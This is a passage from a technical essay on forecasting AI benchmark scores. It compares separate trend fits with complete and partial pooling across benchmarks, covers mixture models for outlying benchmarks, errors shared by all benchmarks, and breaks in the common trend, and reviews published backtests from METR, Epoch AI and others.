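Past scores look much the same whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right, but scores on a new benchmark might not. Under the deep explanation, scores on a benchmark of an unusual skill should rise with the others, whereas under the contingent explanation they will rise only if developers work on that skill. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Forecasters should therefore be more hesitant to pool a new benchmark if developers are not training AI systems for the kind of task it contains.

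### Growth rates across domains

Time horizons allow a more direct comparison of growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from existing benchmarks in fields including science questions, programming, contest mathematics and computer use. The time horizon doubled about every 3 months on mock papers for the AIME mathematics competition and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, though METR used a different method for Tesla.

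AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from 2026, estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI systems complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data.

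The last column of the table gives these doubling times as yearly growth in the log-odds of success. In METR's equation, each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds by a slope β, which averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore adds about 0.6 to the log-odds on tasks of a fixed length, so the growth rate is 0.6 times the number of doublings per year.

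| Domain | Source | Doubling time | Growth rate per year if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | METR | 3 months | 2.4 |
| Software | AISI, from METR's data | 4.2 months | 1.7 |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | 4.7 months | 1.5 |
| Cybersecurity | The Decoder | 5.7 months | 1.3 |
| Self-driving | METR | 20 months | 0.4 |

The growth rates are rough, because they cover different periods and assume the same slope everywhere. The four rates for mathematics, software and cybersecurity would fall well within the invented distribution, which has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.6. The rate for self-driving is almost two standard deviations below the mean. A forecaster has good reasons to exclude it from the pool in advance, because driving takes place in the physical world and self-driving software comes from a different line of development.

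Some of the variation comes from estimation error and changes over time. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months three months later, a change larger than the current difference between cybersecurity and software. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were tested after that, were well above both cybersecurity trends.

Another reason to pool growth rates but not starting levels is that levels vary much more. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, although they were growing at a similar pace. At one doubling every four months, that gap is about two years of progress. METR (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about 2 minutes.

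### What happened when METR borrowed a slope

METR's study also includes a case where complete pooling went wrong. When only overall scores were available for a benchmark, METR could not estimate both the time horizon and the slope, so it assumed a slope of 0.6. METR checked this method on benchmarks with more detailed data.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the true slope was much higher than 0.6. The borrowed slope made the time horizon of o4-mini, a high-scoring AI system, look much longer than the detailed data implied, and made the whole trend too steep.

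A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose all the tasks on a benchmark take people one hour, and an AI system scores 90%, which has log-odds of 2.2. The time horizon is then

2^(2.2/β) hours.

With a slope of 0.6, the estimated time horizon is about 12.7 hours. If the true slope is 1.2, the time horizon is 3.6 hours, and if it is below 0.6, the time horizon is longer than the estimate. METR found that the slope on GPQA Diamond was lower for the strongest AI systems, so no single slope would have worked for every system.

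Partial pooling would have included the uncertainty about the slope, although it would not have revealed the true slope from one overall score. If slopes have a median of 0.6 and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for this time horizon runs from 2.6 hours to more than 800 hours. An interval that wide is a reason to collect results for individual tasks, which METR also recommends.

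### How developers choose what to test

Benchmarks are not a random sample of what AI systems might learn to do. METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly builds tasks that AI systems cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years. METR's cross-domain study adds that developers may choose domains where they expect progress soon after publication, which would make the available benchmarks overstate how fast AI systems improve in general. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best AI systems do badly on them.

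If the new benchmark's designers chose tasks they expected AI systems to manage soon, as the other benchmarks' designers did, the average growth rate of those benchmarks is the right one to borrow. If they chose the tasks for another reason, such as the harm that success could cause, that average is probably too high. If the mean for benchmarks chosen in that way were 1.0 instead of 1.5, the invented benchmark's pooled growth rate would fall from 1.7 to 1.3, and the time from 10% to 50% would rise from 15.5 to about 20 months.

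Filtering tasks by failure can also distort the early growth in a benchmark's scores. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of solving each draft task, and the designers keep only the tasks that it fails on one attempt. Its score at launch is then zero, but if they test it again, it will solve about 20% of the remaining tasks. A later AI system with the same ability would also score about 20%, and a forecaster could mistake this for rapid progress. Designers can avoid the problem by testing the original AI system again on the final set of tasks.

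Selection may continue after a benchmark is launched. If developers lose interest in benchmarks on which scores hardly move, those benchmarks will have few results, and a forecaster who requires a minimum number of results will exclude many of them. Keeping them is better because the hierarchical model already gives less weight to growth rates based on little data.

### Subgroups and predictors

The most obvious way to handle differences between domains is to pool only within each domain. This avoids mixing coding with driving, but it can leave too few benchmarks to estimate the spread between them. In the eight-schools example, even eight groups gave a poor estimate of the spread.

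A nested hierarchical model is a compromise in which each domain has its own mean growth rate, drawn from a distribution shared by all domains. Suppose the invented variance of 0.36 consists of 0.18 between domains and 0.18 within them. If a domain has n well-measured benchmarks, its estimated mean lies n/(n + 1) of the way from the overall mean to the average of those benchmarks, which is halfway with one benchmark and three-quarters of the way with three.

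Suppose three such benchmarks in the invented benchmark's domain have an average growth rate of 2.1. The estimated domain mean is 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.95, and the invented benchmark's pooled rate rises from 1.7 to 2.0. At that rate, going from 10% to 50% takes about 13 months.

But the domain labels may be wrong. In one of Zhu's analyses, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same factor. So did Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had labelled as scientific coding. It was more closely tied to that factor than two of the economic benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues found that some of their more flexible structures fitted almost as well when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Grouping by what a task requires, such as using tools over many steps, may work better than grouping by subject.

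Human completion time is a better predictor in some domains than in others. METR found that it was closely related to difficulty on LiveCodeBench. Substitutes for it are often poor predictors. The length of a video hardly affected success on questions about the video, and the price of freelance programming jobs did not correlate significantly with the success of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

Computer use lies in between. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long computer tasks and grouped the tasks by difficulty for people. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76% were also hard for the agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that were easy for people. The agents often struggled to perceive the screen and interact with it, which completion time does not measure.

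Each added predictor also leaves less data for estimating the spread. With eight benchmarks, adding domain, format and completion time leaves little data for that estimate. The data can usually support only one or two predictors, chosen in advance and given priors that keep their effects modest.

### Heavy-tailed distributions

Even after choosing groups and predictors, a forecaster may have included a benchmark that doesn't belong. Under a normal distribution, one such benchmark affects the pooled estimates for all the others. Suppose nine well-measured growth rates have a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.6. Adding a tenth benchmark with a rate of 4 raises the mean to 1.75 and the spread to 0.97. The invented benchmark's pooled rate would then rise from 1.7 to about 2.1.

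A Student-t distribution reduces this effect because it has heavier tails than a normal distribution, which make an extreme growth rate less surprising. Under a normal distribution, the further an estimate is from the mean, the more pooling moves it, whereas a t distribution limits the movement. For example, if the t distribution has four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.6, an estimate with a standard error of 0.35 can never move by more than about 0.26. Under a normal distribution with the same scale, that estimate would move by about 1.0 if it were 4 above the mean.

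This protection is weak for a sparse benchmark. With a standard error of 1.2, the limit is 3.0, which hardly restricts anything. Replacing the normal distribution with this t distribution raises the invented benchmark's pooled growth rate only from 1.70 to about 1.76. Heavy tails mainly protect benchmarks that have enough results to show they are unusual.

### A mixture for benchmarks that may not belong

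A forecaster can also assign a probability that a benchmark doesn't belong in the pool. This method comes from drug trials with several groups of patients, such as people with different types of cancer. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015) were concerned that ordinary hierarchical models pull estimates for extreme groups too far toward the average, so in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* they proposed a mixture model called EXNEX, for exchangeability–nonexchangeability.

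The mixture lets each group's parameter come either from the shared distribution, whose mean and spread are estimated from the data, or from a separate distribution that the analyst fixes in advance. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* gives the equations for counts of patients who respond to treatment. These equations use a binomial distribution and log-odds, as the growth-curve model does, so they are easy to adapt to benchmarks.

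Neuenschwander and colleagues applied the mixture to two trials, one with three groups and one with four. In simulated data, estimates for extreme groups relied less on data from the other groups, and false positive results increased less than under full exchangeability. They warn that the mixture is harder to specify than an ordinary hierarchical model and requires a good understanding of the context.

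Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forecaster assigns a prior probability of 0.2 that the invented benchmark does not belong in the pool. Its growth rate comes from N(1.5, 0.6²), as before, if it belongs, and from the much wider N(1.5, 2²) if it does not.

The separate fit gave a growth rate of 2.5 with a standard error of 1.2. If the benchmark belongs, this estimate has a normal distribution around 1.5 with variance 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.80, and its density at 2.5 is 0.225. If the benchmark does not belong, the variance is 4 + 1.44 = 5.44, and the density is 0.156. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that it does not belong is

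(0.2 × 0.156) / (0.2 × 0.156 + 0.8 × 0.225) = 0.15.

The probability falls slightly because 2.5 is an ordinary value for a benchmark that belongs. If the benchmark belongs, the pooling formula gives a growth rate of 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.54. If it does not, the weight on its own data is 4/5.44, or 0.74, and the formula gives a rate of 2.24 with a standard deviation of 1.03. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a growth rate of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.66.

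The forecast for going from 10% to 50% is still about 15 months, but the 95% interval now runs from 8 months to 3.7 years, compared with 10 months to 3.4 years under ordinary partial pooling. The chance of a growth rate above 3, which would take the benchmark to 50% in less than nine months, rises from under 1% to about 4%. For a decision about a dangerous capability, that increase could matter more than the change in the average.

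The mixture has a larger effect when the separate fit is more extreme or more precise, as the table shows.

| Separate fit | Standard error | Probability of not belonging | Ordinary partial pooling | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

An estimated growth rate of 3.5 with a standard error of 1.2 raises the probability that the invented benchmark does not belong in the pool only from 0.20 to 0.23. With a standard error of 0.35, which the benchmark would reach after about six results, the same estimate raises the probability to 0.77. While a benchmark has few results, the forecaster's prior judgement largely determines this probability.

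This prior probability has no standard value. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* suggests 0.5 when there is no strong information about whether a group belongs. That value would give the invented benchmark a posterior probability of 0.41 and a growth rate of 1.9. A lower value makes sense if the new benchmark has the same format and domain as many in the pool, and a higher one if it tests a skill that none of the others cover.

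The separate distribution should also be just wide enough to cover the growth rates an unusual benchmark could realistically have. Increasing its standard deviation from 2 to 10 would spread its probability over growth rates as extreme as −18 and 21, leaving much less near the observed 2.5. The posterior probability that the benchmark does not belong would fall to 0.04, and the estimated growth rate would return to about 1.7, so the mixture would do little to prevent excessive shrinkage.

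## Errors that all the pooled benchmarks share

Subgroups, heavy tails and mixtures all deal with benchmarks that differ from the rest. Neither these methods nor more benchmarks can correct an error that moves every benchmark's forecast in the same direction. Such errors are likely because the same AI systems are tested on all the benchmarks. When developers find a better training method, scores on many benchmarks start rising faster at the same time.

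### Common and specific error

Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's growth rate for each of B benchmarks. The error on benchmark j is C + Sⱼ, where C is the same for every benchmark and Sⱼ belongs to that benchmark alone. If C has standard deviation c, each Sⱼ has standard deviation s, and all of them are independent, the variance of the average error is

c² + s²/B.

Averaging cancels the specific errors but leaves C as it was. The table uses the invented values c = 0.4 and s = 0.6.

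| Number of benchmarks | Specific part, s/√B | Total error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The error never falls below 0.4, however many benchmarks are pooled. Ten of these benchmarks reduce the error only as much as about 2.7 benchmarks with fully independent errors would, and adding more never raises that number above 3.25.

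The hierarchical models described so far can't estimate c, because they estimate variation by comparing benchmarks, and C cancels out of every comparison. With ten benchmarks, such a model would give an error of 0.19 when the true figure is 0.44. Estimating c requires comparing periods of time, and even with 50 benchmarks there are few periods to compare, because the benchmarks' common trend has clearly changed only once or twice since 2022.

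For the invented benchmark, partial pooling gave a growth rate of 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.54. Adding an error shared by all the benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.4, raises the growth rate's standard deviation to 0.67. The 95% interval for the time to go from 10% to 50% was 10 months to 3.4 years, and it becomes 9 months to 5.7 years. The interval from complete pooling widens proportionally more, from between 14 and 24 months to between 11 months and 3.5 years.

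A shared error does less harm if it stays constant over time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human completion times behind METR's time horizons. If every completion time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, all the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. That bias would grow with task length and could change the trend, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test it.

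### When the common trend changed

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change of pace in the Epoch Capabilities Index, using 149 AI systems released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set records. Epoch AI compared one line through the records with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best breakpoint was April 8, 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

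The speed-up is better established than its size or date. The model with a breakpoint scored better on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, and it did so in about 90% and 80% of resampled datasets. But the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, so the change may have been gradual.

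The same analysis found that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. This is weaker confirmation than an independent measure would provide, because the two measures cover many of the same AI systems and both depend heavily on programming and mathematics.

In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that records rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other AI systems. Extending the slower line to June 2026 gives an ability of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 that month. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.13, this gap equals 2.4 in log-odds, the difference between a score of 10% and one of 56%. Forecasts would have been too low on every benchmark, and by more on steeper ones.

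An ordinary prediction interval gives little protection against such a change. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the slower trend allows for both scatter around the line and uncertainty about its slope. The interval's upper end was about 139 in mid-December 2024, but OpenAI's o1, released that week, scored 142.7.

### How common is the common trend?

The speed-up may not appear in every benchmark. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in its index, in METR's time horizons and in a combined mathematics index, but none in WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The analysis could also have missed a break in the trend, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

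The pace may also depend on which company leads. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page that includes much later posts, argues that the 2024 break came from OpenAI. Anthropic's AI systems showed no speed-up then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar estimate from METR, based on Anthropic's own index. METR thought AI assistance probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

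nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI did. This matters for forecasts. If AI assistance is speeding up research, growth may keep accelerating, whereas a late gain from a known method could be a single step up to a new steady pace. The record scores alone don't settle which is right.

### Forecasts that trusted the old trend

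On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

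Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. To end the year at 24 hours, the horizon would now have to double only once in almost eleven months, slower than even the old trend. At the recent pace of one doubling every 4.3 months, it would reach nearly 70 hours. By March, Cotra was expecting more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. The lower end would mean hardly any progress since Opus 4.5. But Cotra also gave more direct evidence, which is that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people over eight hours.

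Todd (2026) describes a similar mistake on several benchmarks at once in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025, Todd forecast that scores at the end of 2026 would be 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. By the end of 2025, they were already 40% and 53%. Todd explains that it had been unclear whether the faster trend after 2024 would last, so the forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. In the pooling formula, this puts a weight of 0.5 on the recent data, which was too low.

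Averaging people's forecasts would not have removed the error, because superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), AI experts and the public all predicted, on average, slower progress than occurred. Forecasters who rely on the same history share errors, just as benchmarks do.

### The break in pretraining loss

The newest sign of a change comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. The network's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven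 times as fast.

Benchmark scores and the loss don't always change together. If scores followed the loss closely, every trend fitted to earlier data would now be far too slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which scores rose rapidly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which AI systems learn tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

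Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress happens without any change in loss. Among openly available reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the record for all such models, whatever their loss (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same split held at OpenAI, and the 48% of progress that comes with changes in loss sped up sevenfold, OpenAI's scores on the index would rise almost four times as fast as before.

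Nothing like that has shown up so far. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December that the loss had broken its trend, while Epoch AI's index and MCI, an index in Kinniment and colleagues' November update, had not broken theirs. The researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that AI systems differ in how much they gain from longer outputs.

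The fast decline may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed research and unused computing power all at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up. The break is therefore a good reason to allow for faster growth in a forecast's upper range, but not to multiply the growth rate by seven.

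### Why new benchmarks are most exposed

A new benchmark's few results all come from after a break in the trend, while many of the results behind the group average come from before it. Pooling can then pull a correct estimate for the new benchmark down toward a growth rate that no longer applies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average growth rate was 1.0 before a break and 2.0 after it. (Epoch AI's figures of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year would give 1.1 and 2.0 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.13.) If the older benchmarks' records cover both periods equally, their average is 1.5, the group mean used for the invented benchmark. Suppose also that this benchmark's true rate is 2.5, as its separate fit estimated.

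Pooling toward 1.5 gives a rate of 1.7 and a forecast of 15.5 months to go from 10% to 50%. Pooling toward the current average of 2.0 gives a rate of 2.1 and a forecast of about 12.5 months, which is closer to the correct answer of 10.5 months.

An error in the group mean passes into the pooled estimate multiplied by 1 − w, where w is the weight on the benchmark's own data. With three results, w is 0.2, so the invented benchmark's estimate takes on 80% of the error. With six results, it would take on 25%. The benchmarks that gain most from pooling are therefore also the most affected when the group mean is out of date.

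The fit may partly correct for the break if half the benchmarks were saturated before it and half began after it. The old and new benchmarks would then have different growth rates, which would raise the estimated spread from 0.6 to about 0.78. The larger spread weakens the shrinkage, and the pooled rate becomes 1.8. But the model would be treating a change over time as a lasting difference between benchmarks. Because launch dates are known in advance, these benchmarks are not exchangeable, and the forecaster should include launch date in the model.

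Shrinkage can also be right after a break. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above its line for other AI systems, so part of the change in 2024 looks like a single jump. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.13, that jump adds 0.6 to the log-odds. If the jump fell between the first and last of three results spread over eight months, it would raise the separate fit's growth rate by 0.9 a year, and that extra growth would not continue.

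### Letting the common growth rate change

The most direct remedy is to put the breakpoint into the hierarchical model. Benchmark j has growth rate kⱼ before the break and kⱼ + δⱼ after it, with

δⱼ ~ N(δ, λ²).

Benchmarks with results on both sides of the break determine the average change, δ. For a new benchmark, the model then uses the mean for the later period, μ + δ. The spread λ allows some benchmarks to speed up less than others, as WeirdML may have done.

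A breakpoint helps only once there are enough data to find it. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But they assumed a single sudden break, and note that a real acceleration might be more gradual. The 17-month interval for the date of the 2024 break suggests that real data are less clear.

Another remedy is to give old results less weight. Suppose the break in the invented example happened two years ago and the data go back four years. If a result's weight halves with each year of age, the later period gets 80% of the total weight, and the average growth rate rises from 1.5 to 1.8. The estimate becomes less precise, because the four years of data now count for about as much as 2.5 years with equal weights. The forecaster also doesn't need to date the break, but has to choose how fast the weights fall.

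Letting the growth rate vary over time avoids choosing a single break. The growth rate of benchmark j at time t becomes μ(t) + uⱼ, where uⱼ is the benchmark's lasting difference from the others and μ(t) drifts as a random walk. Over h years, the change in μ has variance q²h. With a large group of benchmarks, the model can estimate the current value of μ much sooner than it could from one benchmark.

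The forecast still has to allow for future drift. If μ starts from its current value, its average over the next h years has a standard deviation of

q√(h/3).

A change from 1.1 to 2.0 over four years is typical of a random walk with q of about 0.46. For a forecast 15.5 months ahead, this gives a common error of 0.3, close to the invented 0.4. But one observed change is hardly enough to estimate q, so the result depends heavily on the prior on q.

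### Four shapes that fit the same past

All these methods must also assume a shape for the future trend. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data that found a doubling time of 4.3 months tested four shapes for the growth of ability. One was a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic and a power law curved upward, and the fourth shape levelled off.

All four fitted equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about 6 points, and the mean squared error of their predicted success probabilities was 0.067 in every case. But their forecasts differed greatly. The curve that levelled off almost never reached tasks that take people a month, while the other three always did eventually. An equal mixture of the two upward curves gave a date around April 2031 for 80% success on tasks that would take a person 125 years, and the straight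 line gave a date about 1.7 years later.

Checking how well each trend shape predicts later results from earlier ones can narrow the choice of shape. Epoch AI tested eight shapes this way, mainly on results up to six months ahead. On the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning models and other AI systems worked best, but several upward curves did nearly as well. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models before they existed.

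A forecaster can give each shape a probability and take the weighted average of their forecasts, instead of choosing one shape. When the shapes fit equally well, these probabilities stay close to their priors. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. The table shows a benchmark that starts at 10% with a growth rate of 2.0, under three invented trends.

| Growth rate after t years | Time from 10% to 50% | Time from 10% to 90% |
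|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 2.0 + 0.5t | 12 months | 22 months |
| 2.0 − 0.5t, until it reaches zero | 16 months | never (levels off at 86%) |

The three trends reach 50% within four months of each other. But a forecaster who gives them equal probability must report a one-in-three chance that scores never reach 90%, and that chance comes entirely from the prior.

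## Whether pooled forecasts beat separate trend fits

No one appears to have published a backtest comparing separate fits, complete pooling and partial pooling on AI benchmark trends. A backtest makes forecasts from data up to a past date and scores them against what followed. Several studies make related comparisons, and most find that pooling improves predictions. But they usually pool something other than growth rates or predict something other than future scores, and few include partial pooling.

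### How to score a forecast

Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster reports a probability q. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (q − Y)², and lower is better. Its expected value is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The best strategy is therefore to report the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

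The absolute error |q − Y| is not proper, because overconfidence can lower the expected error. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, but reporting 1 gives 0.30. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper and penalises confident mistakes severely. If an event given a 1% chance happens, the log score is 4.6, while the Brier score never exceeds 1.

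### Sharing one slope across AI systems

The clearest evidence for pooling comes from METR's time horizons. METR's equation gives each AI system its own slope, which is how fast the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR tested a version in which all AI systems share one slope.

The test used about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI system and each family, METR removed that system's attempts on the family, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. Removing whole families matters because results on a near-copy of a task could reveal the missing result. Of about a dozen methods, the shared slope predicted best on both squared error and log score. METR also tried shrinking each slope toward the average by different amounts. Predictions improved with every increase,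 so complete pooling did best.

In terms of the pooling formula, the best weight on an AI system's own slope was about zero, which implies that the true slopes differ little compared with the error in estimating them. That error is large, even with hundreds of tasks, because a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Sharing the slope lowers the estimate from 12 hours to a little over 8, which is equivalent to about two months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

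Shrinkage can also make estimates worse if it pulls them toward the wrong value. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised large slopes, which pulled every slope toward zero instead of toward the average. The strongest AI systems have mostly attempted tasks shorter than their time horizons, and a curve that is too shallow falls from those results to 50% success at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered the estimated time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. A forecaster who fits growth rates with standard penalised regression could make the same mistake, because shrinking growth rates toward zero would make the forecast dates too late.

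In their reanalysis of METR's time horizons, described earlier, Nguyen and Fithian again compared a shared slope with separate slopes, using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared slope did better on 11 of the 12 measures. Replacing the straight line with their flexible curve, also shared by all the AI systems, improved all 12. METR had tried a separate flexible curve for each system, which did not help. Pooling allowed Nguyen and Fithian to estimate a shape that one system's results could not support. But most of the gain came from AI systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the curves for the strongest systems hardly changed.

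These results favour complete pooling of one parameter across AI systems that attempt the same tasks. Neither analysis uses release dates in the fit, so neither tests a forecast over time. The results also don't show that benchmarks can share a slope. METR's earlier attempt to apply one slope to other benchmarks failed on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope was much higher.

### Forecasting through a general ability score

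Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasting a benchmark's scores directly with forecasting a general ability score and then converting it to a benchmark score. They used 38 AI systems with results on six benchmarks and divided the systems into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

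One general score was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for which of two answers they prefer. The other was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. The table shows the typical error for record-setting systems, in percentage points.

| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 12.5 | 11.9 |
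| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

When forecasts started from release date, the general scores reduced the error by 24% and 34%. When they started from compute, the principal component helped a little and the Elo rating made the forecast much worse. A general score therefore helps only if the forecaster can predict it well.

This is the best available evidence that borrowing from other benchmarks improves forecasts of benchmark scores, but some of the gain may come from extra data on the same benchmark. The direct method used only record-setting systems, while the two-step method fitted each benchmark's S-curve to all the systems tested on it. The test periods were also short, some only two months, and contained few record-setting systems. None of the methods used partial pooling. The two-step method applied the same pace of progress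 to all benchmarks and fitted each benchmark's S-curve separately.

The two tests described earlier each cover only part of this process. In their forecast from September 2024, Ho and colleagues predicted general ability rather than benchmark scores. Zhu predicted scores on a left-out benchmark, but not future scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 AI systems on 133 benchmarks and predicted missing scores from two underlying factors. In one test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released systems using only data on systems released earlier and a few of each new system's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

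Those figures overstate the improvement because they count the known scores as errors of zero. For an AI system with 30 published scores, that alone would roughly halve the median error as the number of known scores rises from one to ten. The rest of the improvement is probably real. But the benchmarks already had results from older AI systems, and the method needs some of the new system's scores, so it can estimate the missing scores after a release but can't forecast what the best AI system will score in a year.

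### The forecasts for early 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. They made one forecast for a simple agent and, where they had the data, another for agents optimised for the benchmark.

On SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% for the simple agent and 87% for the best optimised agents. The forecast for optimised agents was too high, as the record in Xu and colleagues' analysis, which covers 2025, was 79.2%. The best agent that Pimpale and colleagues knew to be using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62.2%. From that score to the record, the log-odds rose by about 0.8, whereas the forecast implied a rise of about 1.4. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not allow for reasoning models.

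On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they forecast 55% and 66%, which were probably too low. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the system solved nearly every challenge within 30 attempts. Allowing 30 attempts makes the test easier, so the size of the error is unclear.

The RE-Bench forecast for the simple agent was 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts. METR includes five RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon suite and scores them as pass or fail. Claude Opus 4.5 failed some attempts at four of them, passing 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the same four 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of the time. Progress was clearly fast, but pass rates can't be converted to the scale of the forecast.

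One forecast was therefore too high, one was probably too low and one can't be scored. These outcomes give no reason to prefer pooled forecasts to separate fits, because Pimpale and colleagues didn't publish separate fits for the same three benchmarks.

### Success rates from a few answers

Other studies test how much past data help when an AI system has answered only a few questions on a new benchmark. In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, entrants submit programs that predict such answers. Each program first predicts without any of the AI system's answers on the benchmark, then is given up to 31 of them, marked right or wrong.

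Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered a simple form of partial pooling. If an AI system has answered s of n questions correctly, the predicted success rate is

(κm + s) / (κ + n),

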